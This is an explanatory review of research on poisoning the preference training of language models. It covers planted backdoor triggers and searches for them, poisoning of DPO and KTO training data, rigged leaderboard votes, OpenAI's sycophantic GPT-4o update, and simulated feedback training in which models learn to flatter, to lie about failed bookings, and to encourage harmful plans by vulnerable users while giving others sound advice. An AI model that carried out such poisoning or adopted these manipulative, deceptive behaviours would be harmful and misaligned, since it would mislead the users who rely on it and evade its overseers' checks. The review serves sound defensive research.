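An operator that suspects a backdoor can search the finished model for the trigger. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest to do this, held with a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The organisers trained five copies of Llama 2 7B, each with a different trigger, and poisoned 25% of the training data to make sure every backdoor was strong. Entrants received the models, the clean training data and a reward model to measure harm. For each model, they had to find a string that made its answers as harmful as possible.

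Guessing the trigger would be hopeless. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 2 has about 32,000 different tokens, so a string of five allows more than $10^{22}$ combinations, and the rules allowed triggers of up to fifteen tokens.

Twelve teams submitted valid entries. The organisers added up the average rewards for the five models, and a lower total meant more harmful answers. The total was 12.0 with no added string and −37.7 with the real triggers. The best team reached −33.4, the second −29.7 and the third −20.4. The last entry did slightly worse than adding no string.

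Krystof Mitka, who came second, recovered one trigger exactly and another without its final character. The organisers had announced a month before the deadline that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English, which let him guess missing pieces of a phrase from the ones he had found.

The winning team found a string for one model that made its answers more harmful than the planted trigger did, although the two shared no tokens. A search can therefore show that a model is unsafe without identifying the trigger. That is enough reason to withhold the model from release, but a poor basis for repairing it, because blocking the discovered string would leave the planted trigger working.

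Both leading entries used a side effect of poisoning. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and training shifts those numbers for tokens that appear unusually often. The entrants could compare the five models to find tokens whose numbers had shifted in only one. A company worried about its own model doesn't have four others with different triggers to compare it with. It could use an earlier version of the model, but ordinary training would have shifted the numbers for many tokens unrelated to a trigger too. The shifts caused by poisoning would also be smaller than in the contest, where a quarter of the training pairs contained the trigger. The entrants also knew from the start that a trigger existed, which a company might not.

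### Is direct preference training easier to poison?

If reinforcement learning is what makes the finished model hard to poison, models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips that stage, should be easier to poison.

Pathmanathan and colleagues appear to confirm this. They report in their abstract that attacks on DPO required poisoning only 0.5% of the data, while earlier attacks on RLHF required at least 4%. They used the same Anthropic dataset, so 0.5% again meant about 212 pairs. They tested versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma with about 7 billion parameters each.

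The lower figure applies only to specially selected pairs, which makes the comparison less striking. Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a clean copy of the model on the whole dataset, then used it to find the pairs that would influence training most if reversed. When they picked pairs at random, as Rando and Tramèr had mostly done, DPO also needed about 4% to 5%. They say DPO showed no extra vulnerability to random poisoning.

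The Llama 2 results show how much the selection matters. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of answers to triggered prompts from 1 to 5, and models with hardly any poison scored around 2. After five passes through the data, selected pairs making up 0.5% of the data produced a rating of 3.42, almost the same as the 3.43 from random pairs making up 4%. After two passes, the selected pairs had produced a rating of only 2.09, so the headline figure also depends on fairly long training.

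Selection works because DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Reversing a pair that a clean model ranks with great confidence creates the largest possible error, so training makes a large correction. Similar selection helped little in Rando and Tramèr's experiments, perhaps because the labels there trained a separate reward model, which was then used to train the finished model.

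A hired labeller would struggle to make this selection because it requires the whole dataset, a cleanly trained copy of the model, and the freedom to decide which pairs to relabel. Using a different model to choose the pairs would not reliably work either. Among the most influential 0.5% of pairs, Mistral and Gemma had 22% in common, but Llama 2 shared almost none with either. An insider with access to the operator's files, or someone who tampers with a dataset before the operator downloads it, could more plausibly carry out this attack than a labeller who sees only assigned tasks.

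Poisoning was much harder without a trigger, because the reversed labels had to outweigh the honest ones on ordinary prompts. Even when Pathmanathan and colleagues selected pairs carefully, they had to reverse 25% of them to match the effect of reversing 50% at random.

### Attacks with other aims and more control

An attacker may want something less dramatic than help with crimes. RankPoison, which Wang, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, reverses selected labels so that a model learns to write longer answers, which cost more to produce, while its safety training stays largely intact. *Best-of-Venom* (2024), by Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, used poisoned preference pairs to make a model mention a chosen target, such as a person or company, favourably or unfavourably. Poisoning between 1% and 5% of the data was enough. A commercial or political sponsor might find either result more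 useful than a model that explains how to make weapons.

*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 models under two kinds of attack, using DPO for the main experiments. In the first, a trigger makes the model mention a chosen name, such as Tesla or Starbucks. The attacker rewrites the preferred answers to include that name, which a labeller who only ranks answers cannot do. In the second, the trigger makes the model's answers less helpful, truthful or honest, or worse at following instructions. This attack was carried out by reversing existing labels, which a labeller could do.

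In the first attack, which poisoned 3% of the data, the trigger raised the frequency of the chosen name by 0.7 percentage points in one model and by 82 points in another, averaged over four names. The second attack poisoned 5% and damaged helpfulness far more than honesty. On an automatic scale where two of the clean models scored about 63 for helpfulness, the trigger lowered helpfulness by 21 to 58 points, while honesty fell by less than 12 points in every model. When the trigger was absent, the poisoned models usually behaved almost like clean ones.

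Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the name attack grew much stronger between half a billion and 14 billion parameters, then weakened somewhat at 32 billion. In the Yi 1.5 family, the larger model resisted slightly better than the smaller one, and both resisted well. Rando and Tramèr had also found that larger size gave no protection, although they compared only two sizes.

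Fu and colleagues describe the effect of the poison share as log-linear, meaning that the logarithm of the name's frequency rises in a straight line with the share. For Llama 3 8B and the name Tesla, their fitted equation is

$$\ln f = 143.37\,s - 7.41$$

where $f$ is the fraction of answers that mention the name and $s$ is the poison share. The fraction is about 0.06% with no poison, 0.25% at a share of 1% and 4.5% at 3%. Each extra percentage point multiplies it by roughly 4.2. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially, but this equation points to a slow start followed by a steep climb. At a share of 0.5%, the name would appear in only about one answer in 800. The equation also can't hold for large shares, because a frequency cannot exceed 100%, and it fitted some combinations of model and name better than others.

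Fu and colleagues also tried several alternatives to DPO. One of them, designed for labels that are wrong at random, gave almost no extra protection against an attacker whose labels all err in the same direction. In another test, they used a series of dates as triggers. Later dates, absent from the training data, also set off the bad behaviour, so an operator who found and blocked the original triggers might not close the backdoor.

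### A poisoned preference that hardly shows

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, give a reason to doubt that DPO is an easy target. They mostly study supervised fine-tuning on datasets that improve a model's test scores while planting a backdoor. When 2% to 10% of the data was poisoned, those attacks succeeded on 82% to 100% of triggered prompts. An appendix reports a similar attempt with DPO, which was meant to make the model express a negative opinion of artificial intelligence in response to any prompt about it.

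Wu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the preference pairs, twice the share that Rando and Tramèr needed. After DPO, the unwanted opinion appeared in 30% of a Pythia model's answers to new prompts on the subject and in 7% of a Qwen model's. Both figures were 1% before DPO.

The models had nevertheless learned the preference. Before training, Pythia gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 6.5% of the poisoned pairs, and Qwen did so in 1.3%. After training, Pythia did so in 98.7% of the pairs and Qwen in 99.6%.

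This gap is possible because DPO compares two answers, and one can be more likely than the other even when the model is unlikely to write either. Suppose the attacker's answer starts with a probability of one in a million and the rejected answer with two in a million. If training raises the first to four in a million and leaves the second unchanged, the attacker's answer becomes twice as likely as the rejected one, but the model will still almost always write something else. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the target answer directly, which may explain why it was so much easier to poison.

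| Experiment with DPO | What the attacker changes | Poison share | Effect of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, random pairs | Labels | 4% | Harm rating of 3.43 out of 5 |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, selected pairs | The most influential labels | 0.5% | Harm rating of 3.42 out of 5 |
| Fu and colleagues, chosen names | Preferred answers | 3% | Name appears 0.7 to 82 percentage points more often |
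| Fu and colleagues, lower quality | Labels | 5% | Helpfulness falls by 21 to 58 points |
| Wu and colleagues | Both answers and their labels | 10% | Unwanted opinion in 7% or 30% of answers |

These results do not show that DPO is generally easier to poison than RLHF with a reward model. The experiments differ in their models, triggers, length of training and measures of success, and Wu and colleagues ran each of their configurations only once. The target behaviour may explain part of the difference. Reversing the labels on harmful requests encourages answers that a model can already give but has been trained to withhold, whereas a model would otherwise seldom give an unprompted opinion about AI. The best available comparison for an ordinary labeller who can only reverse labels on assigned pairs is by Pathmanathan and colleagues, who found the two methods about equally easy to poison.

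### Does the share or the number of poisoned examples matter?

All of these experiments report the attacker's contribution as a percentage. If an attack's success depends on that percentage, an operator can protect itself by collecting more honest data. Expanding a dataset from 42,500 comparisons to a million would raise a 5% share from about 2,100 poisoned comparisons to 50,000, more than most labellers could produce unnoticed. But if success depends on the absolute number of poisoned comparisons, 2,100 would still be enough in the larger dataset.

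Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned samples determined whether an attack worked in two other kinds of training. They first studied pretraining, the initial training on text, using models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models proportionally more text and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked on every size of model with 250, even though these made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

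The next experiments used supervised fine-tuning. In one, the trigger was meant to make Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. In another test, the trigger made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo switch from English to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the whole dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

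Souly and colleagues did not test preference training, and the studies that did cannot settle whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters more. Each raised the poison share within a dataset of fixed size, so the share and the number increased together. Rando and Tramèr found that two passes at a 3% share produced a weaker backdoor than a single pass at 5%, even though the model encountered triggered prompts about 2,550 times in the two passes and about 2,130 times in the single pass. They took this as a sign that the share matters more than the number. But repeating a prompt has less effect than adding a new one, and the reward model in the two-pass case had also been trained on fewer poisoned comparisons.

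Whether honest data dilutes the attack may depend on the stage of RLHF. Training a reward model resembles supervised fine-tuning because the model learns from labelled examples, and the honest examples never contain the trigger, so the finding by Souly and colleagues could well carry over. Reinforcement learning is harder to predict, because the attacker depends on the model to produce harmful answers by itself, and more clean prompts further train the model to refuse. An experiment that kept the same 2,100 poisoned comparisons and steadily added honest ones would show whether an operator can dilute the attack.

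Later training can also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 50 to 100 examples of German questions with English answers, and the trigger lost most of its effect. But they had designed those examples to counter the specific behaviour, and an operator that doesn't know about the backdoor wouldn't know which examples to use. Other research they cite found that backdoors in larger models could survive safety training.

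### From edited datasets to real labellers

Researchers simulated all of these attacks by editing datasets or generating poisoned examples themselves, and none involved a labeller who took the job to sabotage a model. Souly and colleagues say that an adversary could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that this route is less well studied than tampering with text on the public web. They also say they did not show that a backdoor would survive the rest of a realistic training process.

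The percentages therefore measure what happens once bad labels are in the data, not how often labellers try to put them there or get past an operator's checks. Finding a phrase that makes a model misbehave would also not be enough to confirm a real case, because even random strings made one of the five models in the trigger competition noticeably less safe. An investigator would have to trace the behaviour back to particular labels, find out who gave them, and show that the person meant to cause it. The records needed for this belong to the operator and its labelling contractors.

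A real attacker would have an advantage over the simulated one, because a labeller sees answers from the model in training and can learn which prompts produce the most useful pairs. Rando and Tramèr could not adapt their prompts in this way because the answers in Anthropic's dataset came from other models. However, an operator could remove conditions the experiment depended on by comparing labellers with one another or by using different prompts for reinforcement learning.

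These preference experiments also offer little basis for predicting how a frontier model would respond to poisoning. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, and resistance varied greatly between model families of similar size.

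## An ordinary user who teaches a model falsehoods by voting

A hired labeller judges the answers an operator assigns, whereas an ordinary chatbot user chooses the subject but can usually rate answers only with a thumbs up or thumbs down. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one such user could plant a false claim that the model would later repeat to other people.

Developers have had three reasons to think this unlikely. A single user casts a tiny share of the votes, so other users' votes should outweigh theirs. Many researchers also think preference training changes a model's tone, style and readiness to refuse but not its knowledge. And users can rate only what the model has written, so they seem unable to add their own words to the training data.

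### How a false statement gets into the votes

Users can influence the text they rate because they write the prompts. An attacker can set up a conversation in which the model sometimes gives a true statement and sometimes a false one, then approve only the false one and possibly mark down the true one. If the operator trains on these ratings, the model becomes more likely to produce the false statement, and this may also happen to some extent in conversations where nobody has suggested it.

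This works best when the model could go either way. Approving an answer that the model was certain to give teaches it almost nothing, and the attacker never gets to approve an answer that the model never gives. Suppose the model chooses between just two statements and picks the false one with probability $p$. Approving it shifts the log odds in its favour by an amount proportional to $1-p$, and the attacker gets the chance to do so in a fraction $p$ of conversations. The average shift per conversation is therefore

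$$\text{average shift} \;\propto\; p\,(1-p)$$

This is 0.25 when $p$ is 50%, 0.09 when it is 10% and about 0.01 when it is 1%. An attacker who gets the false statement half the time makes about 25 times as much progress per conversation as one who gets it 1% of the time. Marking down the true statements as well doubles the shift at every value of $p$. The formula applies at the start of training with KTO, the method for single likes and dislikes, when every rating has the same weight.

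### Choosing between two statements

Hilel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, using KTO. Their basic training set had 2,000 examples. The simulated attacker supplied 10% of them, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers that represented feedback from honest users.

In one experiment, the attacker tried to teach the model that an invented animal lived in the African jungle. Hilel and colleagues then gave the trained model a question with two possible answers and checked which one it assigned a higher probability. The false answer was more probable 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards. The figure was 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the sort of question that other users would ask, which helped the falsehood generalize.

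They also wrote false answers directly into the training data, which an ordinary user cannot do, and this raised the figure to 97%. An attacker limited to voting on the model's own answers therefore achieved about two-thirds of the possible gain. Scores on a short general-knowledge benchmark barely changed in any of these tests, so an operator relying on such a benchmark would not notice the attack.

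The attacker next promoted false financial headlines about Apple, the S&P 500 share index, the Federal Reserve and US unemployment. Even without poisoning, the model preferred these to true statements in 34% of tests, which Hilel and colleagues attribute to its small size and tendency to make things up. The attack raised the figure to about 81%.

They then varied the amount of ordinary feedback. Adding 1,000 poisoned examples to 2,000 ordinary ones raised the attack's success rate from 27% to 85%. Adding 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones raised it from 32% to 73%. Hilel and colleagues conclude that ordinary feedback does little to protect the model. Five times as much ordinary feedback did cut the attacker's gain from 58 percentage points to 41, but a 73% success rate is still high when ordinary examples outnumber poisoned ones by ten to one.

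However, these honest ratings had little chance to help. Zephyr had already trained on UltraFeedback, so training on it again should barely have changed the model, and the ordinary examples were about unrelated subjects. Nobody in the simulation marked down a false headline about the Federal Reserve, but in a real product many people ask about interest rates, and some would notice a mistake. The result applies better to subjects that nobody else rates, such as the invented animal.

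Hilel and colleagues also taught the model to write insecure code. The attacker rewarded programs that switched off the check that a website is genuine, which would let a third party intercept the data. The model's preference for the insecure version rose from at most 3% to 53%. Hilel and colleagues write that a few hundred poisoned ratings can shift a model's behaviour, but in this experiment the attacker supplied 2,000 of the 5,000 examples (40%).

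### Answering without a list of choices

A test with two answers shows the model the false statement, which ordinary users seldom do. Hilel and colleagues therefore also tested open-ended answers, and the results were much more mixed. Insecure code appeared in 60% of these answers, but the invented facts mostly did not appear. They appeared in 16% of answers only when the attacker supplied 5,000 of the 10,000 training examples.

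GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored each answer in these tests from 0 to 1. Repeating the planted claim counted for 70% of the score and subtler signs of influence for 30%. Answers that scored at least 0.4 counted as poisoned. An answer that only hinted at the claim could score at most 0.3, so the figure for invented facts may leave out some weaker effects.

Hilel and colleagues also changed the training settings for the open-ended tests. They used a learning rate five times lower and went through the data three times instead of once, because KTO might otherwise have made the model collapse. These changes may explain part of the gap between the two kinds of test. But the gap also resembles the result of the DPO experiment by Wu and colleagues in the previous section, in which models learned to rank the attacker's answer above another one but still rarely wrote it.

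Insecure code may have been easier to teach because it requires only one small change to a program the model would write anyway. To describe the invented animal, the model has to write a whole sentence it would otherwise almost never produce. The code result is also more worrying, since people often run a program without reading every line, while a strange claim about an animal is easy to look up.

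The training method also mattered. When Hilel and colleagues used DPO instead of KTO on the same model and data, the attack's success rates were only 11% and 5%. They describe these results as comparable to KTO's, which is hard to reconcile with the numbers.

The attack changed which factual claims the model treated as probable, so these results weaken the idea that preference training changes only style. They don't show that a user can easily make a model state a new falsehood unprompted.

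### What a production system would add

Hilel and colleagues could not test commercial providers' filters, and they acknowledge that the filters may already block the attack. They also tested only one model, with two invented animals, four headlines and one coding flaw.

An operator could notice the simplest version of this attack because it leaves hundreds of similar prompts containing the same false statement. The operator could delete near-duplicates, exclude prompts that dictate the answer, or check each user's record, as Meta's researchers did for BlenderBot 3. A careful attacker would reword the prompts and spread them over many accounts, but Hilel and colleagues did not test whether the attack still works after those changes.

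Many operators also process ratings before using them. In the experiments, the model trained directly on text the attacker approved. If an operator instead uses ratings to train a reward model, the attacker faces the same obstacle as Rando and Tramèr's labeller, because the main model must produce the falsehood on its own before training can reinforce it.

A real service's size would also help protect it if success depends on the attacker's share of the ratings rather than on how many they submit. That question is still open for preference training, as discussed in the previous section, and a test with at most 10,000 ordinary examples can't settle it.

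OpenAI used votes of this kind in the GPT-4o update described in the next section, so they do reach major products. An operator that trains directly on unfiltered likes and dislikes should take the attack seriously, especially if its model writes code. But the evidence doesn't show that one user could change what a leading chatbot tells everyone else.

### Rigged votes on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards provide more evidence on what a few dishonest voters can do against a crowd. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. It ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which also underlies reward models (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026, *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*). On a leaderboard, the formula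 gives each model a single score.

A high leaderboard rank brings publicity and customers, so a developer has a motive to cheat. To cheat, it must first identify which answers came from its own model. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) did this with more than 95% accuracy for most models they tested, using carefully chosen prompts and a simple classifier that counted the words in each answer. They then simulated the attack offline with about 1.7 million past votes.

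| Change in rank | Votes for the promoted model | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs far more conversations than votes because the site picks models at random and seldom picks the promoted one. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use the other conversations too, by voting in every comparison. If the promoted model ranks just below a rival, any vote against that rival helps. Other votes help indirectly. Beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one, so raising the score of a model that the promoted one has often beaten also raises the promoted one's score.

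Under ideal conditions, 20,000 votes of this kind lifted models by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who voted only when the promoted model appeared. The gain was still at least five places when the promoted model never appeared. Cho and Kim (2026, *InterPol*) confirmed the advantage in their own simulations. Voting against competitors cut the number of conversations by about 70%, while a better method of recognising models reduced it by only about 19%.

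*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller public set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Many models rose two or three places when the attacker controlled less than 2% of the votes. The studies' estimates of the effort needed seem to conflict, but they are closer if every conversation is counted. The 45,000 conversations in the table equal about 2.6% of the 1.7 million past votes, and Min and colleagues' 20,000 votes equal about 1.2%.

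Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that reversing just three of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. But they searched the whole dataset for the most influential votes, and no visitor can reverse other people's votes. Adding nine well-chosen votes also changed the leader, though a real attacker could not choose which models to compare. These figures show how narrow the lead was rather than how hard an attack would be. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the new order to be statistically clear, they needed 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets.

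### Defences against vote rigging

Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with Chatbot Arena's developers to find out which defences would make cheating expensive. They estimated that without defences, cheating would cost about \$440, nearly all of it for building the classifier. The site already had protection against bots, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for malicious users, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHA tests.

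Requiring every prompt to be new would force the attacker to build a new classifier each time, at about \$2.20 per prompt, or \$99,000 for 45,000 conversations. The rule would do less against a developer promoting its own model, because the developer could hide a recognisable pattern in the model's answers or keep a copy of everything the model writes.

The site can also look for unusual voting patterns. Someone who always favours one model and otherwise votes at random is easy to spot. Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that an attacker could avoid detection by voting in line with the published ranking in all other comparisons. The site could publish slightly wrong scores and watch for people whose votes match them, but this would also give honest readers a less accurate ranking.

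Min and colleagues tested three defences. Suspending users who kept casting the same vote removed 80% of the gain from one simple attack. A statistical test for odd voting caught more sophisticated attackers, but when they cast about 20% of their votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20% and their gain in rank shrank by less than 15%. The third defence threw out any vote that past results made unlikely, but the best attacks still gained six or seven places under its strictest setting. It would also throw out honest votes for a weak model that happened to give the better answer.

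Fleisig and colleagues describe another method, in which the attacker asks questions that suit the promoted model. All the votes can be honest, so no check for dishonest votes would catch it. In the researchers' simulation, extra comparisons in Hungarian moved one model from 33rd place to 18th. They suggest sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight, so that a large number of questions in one language can't dominate the ranking. An operator that trains on user feedback has a similar problem, since its users decide which subjects the ratings cover.

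All of these attacks took place in simulations. In January 2025 Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard.

### Whether a larger crowd gives more protection

Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of rigged votes needed grows roughly in line with the size of the leaderboard. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a model has won a fraction $w$ of $n$ honest comparisons and the attacker wants to raise that fraction to $w'$. The number of extra wins required is

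$$k = n\,\frac{w'-w}{1-w'}$$

Raising a model's win rate from 60% to 61% takes about 513 extra wins if the model has 20,000 honest votes, and about 5,130 if it has 200,000. The real ranking also depends on which opponents the model faced, but more honest votes make it harder to manipulate in much the same way.

As the first section explained, honest votes on other subjects hardly dilute a falsehood about an obscure one. A million extra users who rate recipes and homework help won't correct a claim about a made-up animal. A large crowd therefore protects a ranking of models much better than it protects a chatbot's answers on a subject that only the attacker rates.

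Limits on each account also work better for leaderboards. If each account were limited to ten conversations, an attacker who needed 45,000 conversations to manipulate a leaderboard would have to open 4,500 accounts. Twenty accounts could supply the 200 poisoned ratings in the experiment with the invented animal, assuming every conversation produced a usable rating. But a leaderboard shows the attacker whether the votes are working, while someone trying to teach a chatbot a falsehood has to wait for a new version of the model and then test it.

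A developer could also train a reward model on leaderboard votes, since LMArena has published more than 100,000 of them under a licence that allows reuse. The rigging experiments measured only changes in rank, so they do not show that any developer has trained a model on rigged votes. Such training would mostly teach the developer's model to write like the model the attacker had promoted, which would do little harm unless the promoted model's answers were harmful.

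## Well-meaning users who reward flattery: GPT-4o in April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. Most of the users whose ratings contributed to this had probably just clicked thumbs up on answers they liked. They were not trying to plant a falsehood or rig a ranking.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In one widely shared example, it congratulated a user who had stopped taking prescribed psychiatric medication. That weekend OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", as Engadget's *OpenAI rolls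 back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported.

Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on Tuesday and a longer one on 2 May. In the first, it put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

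### How an added reward can change the winner

OpenAI trains its model updates with several rewards, including ones for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each reward helps determine how the model behaves.

The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI published neither the weights nor a comparison with a model trained without the new reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase in sycophancy came from the ratings.

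OpenAI may already have trained its models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings before this update. In its first post, it described such ratings as one of the ways it teaches its models to follow its principles. The update apparently added a separate reward based on them.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can give either an honest answer or a flattering one. The main reward gives the honest answer 8 points and the flattering one 6, while a reward for user approval gives them 4 and 9. If approval has a share $w$ of the total weight, each answer's score is

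$$r = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{approval}}$$

| Answer | No weight on approval | 20% on approval | 40% on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8.0 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Flattering | 6.0 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

The flattering answer scores higher overall once approval has more than about 29% of the weight. If two separate changes each moved 20% of the weight to approval, either would look harmless alone, but together they would make the flattering answer score higher. The honest answer would have the higher main reward in every case.

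Meta has published the reward weights it used in a similar experiment. When Han and colleagues trained a chatbot on users' Love reactions, they gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, then added the Love reward at 0.1 or 0.3. They applied each reward to its own set of prompts, so the rewards were never added together for a single answer, but all three influenced the same model. In a live test, the lower Love weight raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7% and the higher one by 28%. The model's helpfulness score fell by about 4% and 16%, respectively.

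The model also learned to say goodbye more often. Users often left a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. With the higher weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to a user typing gibberish. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions, though no user had requested either change.

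### Why the update passed its tests

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, had experienced staff chat with the model, carried out safety tests, and gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions.

The automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly dealt with malicious users who try to get something dangerous out of the model, so a model that encourages a well-meaning user to make a bad decision could pass them.

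The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it measured much the same thing. It counted thumbs up and thumbs down, users' preferences between answers, and how much they used the product. A model trained partly to win approval was likely to do well on it. Han and colleagues found that across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the average score from their Love reward model correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in Love reactions. Tests that measure users' approval can't show whether the advice they liked was good for them.

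Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive figures than to these impressions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

### Whose goal did the model learn?

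The users whose feedback contributed to this harm did not intend it. Someone who liked hearing that their business plan was brilliant was approving one answer, without asking for a model that praises everyone's plans. Training turned many such approvals into a general tendency to flatter, which affected people who had never rated anything, including some who were angry or in distress.

The defences in the earlier sections would do little here. A troll filter relies on the majority, which in this case may have favoured the pleasing answer. Adding more honest votes would not help either, because honest votes caused the problem. An attacker like the one in Hilel and colleagues' experiments uses the same feedback buttons, but at least leaves an unusual pattern that an operator could look for.

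Users contributed a preference for pleasant answers, which is ordinary and often reasonable. OpenAI decided to turn that preference into a reward, chose how much it should count, and then trusted a similar measure over its own testers. Users could not see or change any of this. OpenAI seems right to have accepted that interpreting feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility".

Operators also have a commercial reason to value approval. Han and colleagues found that a 10-percentage-point higher share of thumbs-up ratings on a new user's first day went with 5% higher odds that the person would still be using Meta AI in the second week. This is only a correlation, but it helps explain why a company might give such ratings more weight than they deserve.

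### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how extreme the effects of this kind of training could be. They began with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, played by another language model that also rated the conversations. The researchers labelled the highest-rated conversations thumbs up and the lowest-rated thumbs down, trained the model on them with KTO, and repeated the process with the updated model.

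| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do | To encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after making that choice | To leave out the drawbacks |
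| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. At first, all the simulated users rewarded it, which is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value hard truths. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only a minority of users who rewarded harmful behaviour. Each prompt included a short description of the user, in which vulnerable users appeared gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and the others appeared independent.

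Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the descriptions it was given distinguished vulnerable users by something other than gullibility.

Feedback from the other 98% could not cancel out this minority's influence because the model earned the most approval by giving each group what that group rewarded. The description of the user worked like a backdoor trigger, although nobody had planted it deliberately.

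These experiments show what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but they don't measure how many real users would. The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward such answers, and acknowledge that the setup for risky choices was unrealistic because the harmful choice always led to a good experience. Real users also rate few of the messages they read, so a small group of vulnerable users might give too little feedback for a model to learn to recognise them.

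### Safeguards that hid the problem

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could have made an operator more confident in a model that was still harmful.

The researchers also used GPT-4o mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, and in the booking setting it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings. But the model then learned to discourage people from travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination, which was harder for the filter to detect as manipulation.

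Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also failed to detect much of the damage. When 2% of the therapy users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. A test will probably not reveal the behaviour if it never includes the kind of user the model has learned to exploit.

When the researchers asked the trained model to write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This suggests that reading the reasoning would not reliably catch the problem. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so these justifications don't prove that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

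Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, so the effect was not limited to one small model. Williams and colleagues did not study real users, but they cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year in which RLHF taught models to convince human evaluators that wrong answers were right. In the later GPT-4o episode, a major product drifted towards pleasing its users after a change that included their ratings. Neither case shows a model singling out vulnerable people in real use.

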